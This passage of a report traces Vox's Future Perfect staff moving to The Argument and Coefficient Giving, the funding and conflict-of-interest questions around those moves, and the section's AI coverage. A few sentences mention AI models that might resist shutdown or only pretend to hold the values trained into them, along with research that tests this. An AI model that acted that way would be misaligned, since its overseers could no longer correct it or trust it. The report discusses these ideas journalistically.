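The Argument began publishing on 18 August 2025. Demsas, its editor-in-chief, had just left The Atlantic and wanted a publication that would argue for liberalism as well as against its enemies. On The New Bazaar's *Attention and the Possibility of Persuasion* (2025), she described liberals as people who want a society where those with deep differences can live together with as little coercion as possible, and she included libertarians and some conservatives. The magazine's writers argue with each other in print, sometimes rudely. Piper said that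 in the first of these exchanges, she and a colleague called each other idiots and meant it.

The company raised about $4 million from investors at a valuation of $20 million. According to Tani, the investors included Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, Rachel Pritzker, Gaurav Kapadia, Susan Mandel, John Wolthuis, Simone Coxe and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The economist Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures programme also gave the company a grant.

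Open Philanthropy's money matters most for Piper's work on AI, because the organisation is a large funder of AI safety. In her 2019 talk, she said she expected Future Perfect to refuse money from Open Philanthropy, but six years later she joined a publication it had invested in. Open Philanthropy's share of the $4 million is unclear, and there is no evidence that it has influenced an article, but her worry about readers' trust applies here too.

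The sharpest criticism of the funding came from the left. Silverman (2025), writing in The Nation in *A Losing “Argument”*, pointed to the publication's wealthy backers, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Enron trader John Arnold. He suggested that demands such as redistribution might look illiberal to writers whose pay depends on very rich people's goodwill. He also rejected the idea that illiberalism on the left was comparable to the danger from the right, and saw little new in a staff of well-known commentators.

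The point about incentives is fair, and it would apply to most publications with wealthy backers. Silverman's description of Piper's Vox columns as "tech-boosting" is less convincing, because her best-known reporting of the previous year had forced one of the world's most prominent tech companies to apologise to its former employees.

Another critic, the Revolving Door Project, objected to the magazine before it launched, having obtained an invitation to prospective funders. The invitation described The Argument as a "pro-abundance magazine". The abundance movement wants government to make it easier to build housing, energy and transport. Demsas told Tani that the magazine had no formal relationship with the movement, though its growth agenda would certainly be part of the coverage. The Revolving Door Project also accused the magazine of enforcing centrist orthodoxy. Demsas disputed this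 in Prospect's *Jerusalem Demsas on the fight for radical liberalism* (2025), but her reply did not address the question of the magazine's funders. She argued that liberalism is a radical idea because it asks people with very different beliefs to live together.

### Piper's AI writing at The Argument

AI remained part of Piper's job at The Argument. *The Team* lists her subjects as AI, tech, science and politics, and Demsas's launch note, *Welcome to The Argument*, includes the governance of AI among the magazine's topics. Future Perfect chose subjects by asking which problems mattered most, and its writers came to AI largely through the risk of catastrophe, whereas The Argument approaches technology through its effect on a free society. When Demsas discussed AI on The New Bazaar, she asked whether a person is free if he is so hooked on AI-generated entertainment that he can do nothing else.

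On 10 December 2025 Piper published *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*. "Cope" is internet slang for a comforting story people tell themselves to avoid an unpleasant fact, which according to the subtitle is that AI "isn't going away or even slowing down". In 2018 she had needed to persuade readers that powerful AI might one day exist, but now she was writing for people who used it and, in her view, still underestimated it. The article was for paying subscribers, a narrower audience than the primer's general readers.

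She also covered a wide range of other subjects, as she had at Vox. A wiki entry on Piper describes her reporting on whether gains in children's reading scores after state literacy reforms were real. Critics suspected that officials had manipulated the tests or excluded weaker pupils. Piper reviewed the methods and concluded that most of the gains were genuine.

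## Dylan Matthews's departure and the team that remained

Dylan Matthews, who created Future Perfect and had been its head writer since 2018, left Vox in late 2025 to work for Open Philanthropy. *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025) reported the move on 28 October, about ten weeks after the news of Kelsey Piper's job at The Argument. Matthews started in December, after Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His exact last day at Vox is unclear.

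After Matthews left, none of the launch writers remained. Abby Higgins had stopped writing for the section by February 2019, and Piper had left by August 2025. Sigal Samuel, who arrived less than five months after the launch, was now the longest-serving writer.

Roush did not report Matthews's reasons for leaving. Matthews published an essay about his departure around January 2026, according to YesPress' *Dylan Matthews*.

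Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* lists him as an associate program officer for the Abundance and Growth Fund, a job outside AI. Coefficient Giving set up the $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and innovation, partly by removing rules that raise costs. Matthews leads the fund's work on state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its own policies) and Coefficient Giving's work on interdisciplinary and new areas.

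The work suits his interests. His biography at Mother Jones, which has republished his reporting, lists global health, pandemic prevention, anti-poverty efforts, economic policy and arguments about philanthropy (Mother Jones' *Dylan Matthews*). It does not mention AI, although his 2023 profile of Anthropic was one of the section's most detailed AI stories.

### The team at the end of 2025

The best guide to the rest of the team is Vox Media's *Deputy Editor, Future Perfect* (2025), a job advertisement from 16 August. The new editor would manage the writers Samuel, Kenny Torrella and Marina Bolotnikova. This list did not cover everyone who wrote for the section, since it left out Matthews, who had not yet left. When Bryan Walsh was away, the new editor would run the section with a "fellow deputy editor", presumably Izzie Ramirez, who stayed until 2026.

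The three writers covered subjects including ethics, AI safety and policy, factory farming, and policymaking in areas like housing and science. Vox did not say who covered which subject, but Samuel almost certainly covered AI. Torrella wrote a newsletter about meat, and Vox had originally hired Bolotnikova as an editor with a focus on animal welfare.

The team also included three fellows, whom Vox mentioned in early 2026. Vox's fellowships start in the summer and last a year, so they had probably been there since mid-2025. With Walsh and Ramirez, the team had at least eight people at the end of 2025, or nine if Vox had filled the new deputy's post. The section had been about as large in August 2022, but it had since lost its two most experienced writers on AI, and the fellows were mostly early in their careers.

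Samuel was now the main AI writer. Walsh also wrote about AI, along with population, climate and scientific progress, as Roush noted when he left. It is unclear how much that year's fellows contributed to AI coverage.

### Samuel on the minds of machines

Samuel's 2025 author biography describes her as a senior reporter and co-host of the Future Perfect podcast who writes mainly about "the future of consciousness". It accompanies her article *AI systems could become conscious. What if they hate their lives?*, which was published by August 2025. Piper's 2018 primer had described AI as a danger to people, but Samuel asked whether people might come to harm AI by building systems that can suffer and then treating them badly.

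That depends on whether anyone could tell that a system was conscious. Samuel described one test proposed by Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, and her colleague Edwin Turner. They assume that some questions are easy for anyone who has had conscious experience and hard for anything that hasn't. An examiner would ask the AI a series of such questions and judge how well it understood them, according to a summary by FQxI, a research institute that Schneider advises.

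This is difficult with today's chatbots because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about inner experience. A system with no experience could still give convincing answers, so a pass would be strong evidence only if the system had never seen such writing.

On 28 January 2026 Vox published Samuel's interview with Amanda Askell, the philosopher at Anthropic who wrote most of the document that describes the character the chatbot Claude should have. In *Claude has an 80-page “soul document”* (2026), Samuel explained that Askell had first trained Claude on specific rules and principles, but later decided that it needed something broader, the knowledge of how to be a good person.

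Samuel identified this as virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle. A virtue ethicist tries to develop good judgment, including about when a rule like "never lie" should give way, while a strict rule-follower applies it everywhere. The difference matters whenever one of a chatbot's millions of users asks for help with a mental health problem or for instructions to build a bomb.

The document also deals with shutdown, which Piper had expected a capable system to resist. Askell and her co-authors ask Claude not to resist it, and admit to feeling "the pain of this tension". They are unsure whether Claude can suffer, and they apologise in case they are contributing to something like suffering.

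Samuel first asked whether any of this works, and how Askell could be sure she was shaping Claude's values rather than the values Claude pretends to have. Askell replied that she wanted more and better science on the question. Meanwhile, she often judges a model as a whole, by whether training on the document seems to give its answers more nuance and understanding. This doesn't remove the doubt, because a model that was good at pretending would give nuanced answers too. Evan Hubinger had been trying to test a version of the same problem at Anthropic when Matthews visited in 2023.

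The interview soon drew ridicule. Bender and Hanna, who host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, read from it to an audience that shouted "Ridicule as praxis!" at the word "soul". Samuel had made the interview easier to mock by reporting that Claude, "like a child seeking its parent's approval", had begged her to ask whether Askell was proud of it. Such language can lead readers to assume that Claude has feelings, which the interview otherwise leaves open.

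Alex Hanna introduced Future Perfect to the audience as Vox's "Effective Altruist thing". Emily M. Bender also objected to the name, because she resented the section for taking it from a verb tense.

### Effective altruism in the job advertisements

Hanna's description was close to Vox's own. In the August 2025 advertisement, the company called Future Perfect "inspired and informed by effective altruism", the same words it had used to recruit fellows in 2021. When Vox Media advertised for a deputy editor again in early 2026, the phrase was missing, though the sentences around it were nearly identical.

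Someone probably removed it on purpose, since the remaining text reads smoothly. But the surviving version, a copy on the jobs site Mediabistro, breaks off in the middle of a later sentence. Copies of job advertisements often lose text. BloggingPro's copy of Vox's August advertisement, *Deputy Editor, Future Perfect*, lacks the whole introduction, including the reference to effective altruism.

The two advertisements were also for different jobs. The first was for a permanent post managing staff writers. The second was for a 16-month post managing the three fellows, editing the newsletter and helping to choose the next class of fellows. A different manager may have written the second advertisement.

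The best evidence against a break with the movement is Vox Media's advertisement *Future Perfect Fellow*, which had an application deadline of 12 May 2026. In it, Vox described the section as "inspired in part by the philosophy of effective altruism" and asked for familiarity with the movement's ideas. The connection is weaker than in the August advertisement, and Vox might have deliberately distanced itself somewhat after the Bankman-Fried scandal. The wording might also be older, because employers reuse their advertisements. At most, the missing phrase suggests that Vox was less keen to lead with the movement's name when it hired editors.

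The lists of subjects changed too. In August 2025 Vox listed "the frontiers of artificial intelligence and biotechnology" fifth of six. In early 2026 "emerging technology and artificial intelligence" came first. The earlier list also included "catastrophic and existential threats, both natural and technological", which became "catastrophic risks to humanity, including pandemics and nuclear war", with no mention of AI. The order and wording of subjects in a job advertisement are weak evidence, but they may suggest that AI had become more important to the section and less closely tied to catastrophe.

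Vox was more explicit about its plans in the fellowship advertisement. The section expected to "double down" on AI and global health policy, and applicants would get extra credit for experience in either. An unnamed donor's "generous grant" was to pay for three fellows from July 2026. So after Piper and Matthews left, Vox intended to cover AI more, at least partly with journalists on one-year contracts.

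### A new owner and another round of departures

Ramirez quit in 2026 to start Ardently, a magazine for young women and queer people that she plans to launch as an app in 2027. In *An ex-Vox editor is building a 'Teen Vogue for the 2030s'* (Williams, 2026), she said she admired Future Perfect's focus on problems that people can solve, but thought much of its writing was for older, highly educated readers and policymakers. She wanted to reach people her own age who felt hopeless and had stopped reading the news. None of these reasons concerned AI. The month she left is unclear, but the early 2026 advertisement describes almost exactly the work she had been doing, so Vox was probably looking for her replacement.

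By mid-June Vox was also looking for an editorial director. Vox Media's *Editorial Director* asked for someone who could "pressure-test a thesis about AI governance" as readily as improve the opening of a story about pandemics. The job covered Future Perfect, the climate and health teams, and Down to Earth, Vox's biodiversity coverage. Walsh already had a similar post, so Vox may have known he was leaving or been reorganising the teams under him.

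Whoever took the job would also help with fundraising, working with Vox's director of development on grant-funded projects and contributing to the proposals. Vox maintains that donors have no say over Future Perfect's articles. That can be true even though an editor helps decide what to offer donors, but it means the person in charge of the coverage also has to think about what donors will pay for.

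In May, James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, agreed to buy Vox, New York magazine and the Vox Media Podcast Network, about half of the old Vox Media. The New York Times put the price at more than $300 million. Murdoch is Rupert Murdoch's younger son and is less conservative than his father. He left the board of the family's News Corporation in 2020 over differences about content and direction, according to *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’* (Noveck, 2026). Lupa Systems completed the purchase in July and kept Jim Bankoff as chief executive. There is no sign that the new owner has interfered with Future Perfect or its AI coverage.

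On 20 August Vox laid off four people. Swati Sharma, the editor-in-chief, told staff that the site would focus on five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) cites a source who said the cuts were unrelated to the sale. Agility PR's *August 2026, Vox cuts jobs in first restructuring since James Murdoch’s takeover* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, presents them as part of a change in editorial focus.

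Neither account identifies the four people or their teams, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for Future Perfect. The five new priorities are also hard to interpret. AI could easily count as a change in society or a shift in power. Catastrophic risk, global poverty and philanthropy, which the section was created to cover, have no obvious place on the list, and factory farming fits only if it counts as part of the natural world.

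Four days later Roush reported that Walsh had left for Coefficient Giving, where he would be a senior editor and writer. No evidence connects his departure to the layoffs. Roush did not name a successor, and it is unclear who has led Future Perfect since, or whether Vox filled the editorial director job it advertised in June.

### From covering a grantmaker to working for it

Matthews and Walsh both went to work for Coefficient Giving, an organisation that their section covered. Besides AI safety, it funds work on global health, farm animals and housing, which Future Perfect also writes about. It had invested in The Argument before changing its name, so by the end of August 2026 Piper, Matthews and Walsh all worked either for Coefficient Giving or for a publication it had backed.

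The general worry about such moves is that journalists may go easy on a possible employer long before anyone offers them a job. Future Perfect's coverage of the grantmaker was warm. On 18 November 2025 Vox published Walsh's interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, as *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). The introduction praised the organisation as unusual in having both enough money and enough rigour to make progress on very large problems. The interview was to cover how the organisation weighed AI against more immediate needs in global health. Matthews's new job there had been public for three weeks, and Walsh himself joined the grantmaker nine months later.

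The section also put Oliver Kim, a research fellow at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, on its Future Perfect 25 list and praised his work as "approachable without being glib". Coefficient Giving repeated the praise in its December newsletter.

There are innocent explanations for all of this. According to the same introduction, the grantmaker had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, some of it to programmes that had saved an estimated 100,000 lives. A section about doing good effectively had good reasons to admire that record and to cover the grantmaker's new name, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced on the day of the interview. Matthews had also said in print for years that he was an effective altruist. His beliefs could explain both his sympathy for the organisation and his wish to work there, without one having influenced the other.

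The dates when each man began talking to the grantmaker about a job matter most, but they are not public. If Walsh was not thinking of leaving in November 2025, the interview was ordinary journalism, but if he was already in talks, another reporter should have done it. Walsh's move raises a more serious question for AI coverage than Matthews's does, because Walsh edited the section and wrote about AI himself, while Matthews went to a fund for economic growth.

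Vox already discloses a different conflict in Samuel's interview with Askell, which includes a note about the BEMC Foundation and its main funder's investment in Anthropic. It is unclear whether Vox has adopted a similar note for Coefficient Giving. One would be useful because Future Perfect staff who now write about AI safety funding are likely to be writing about their former editor's employer.
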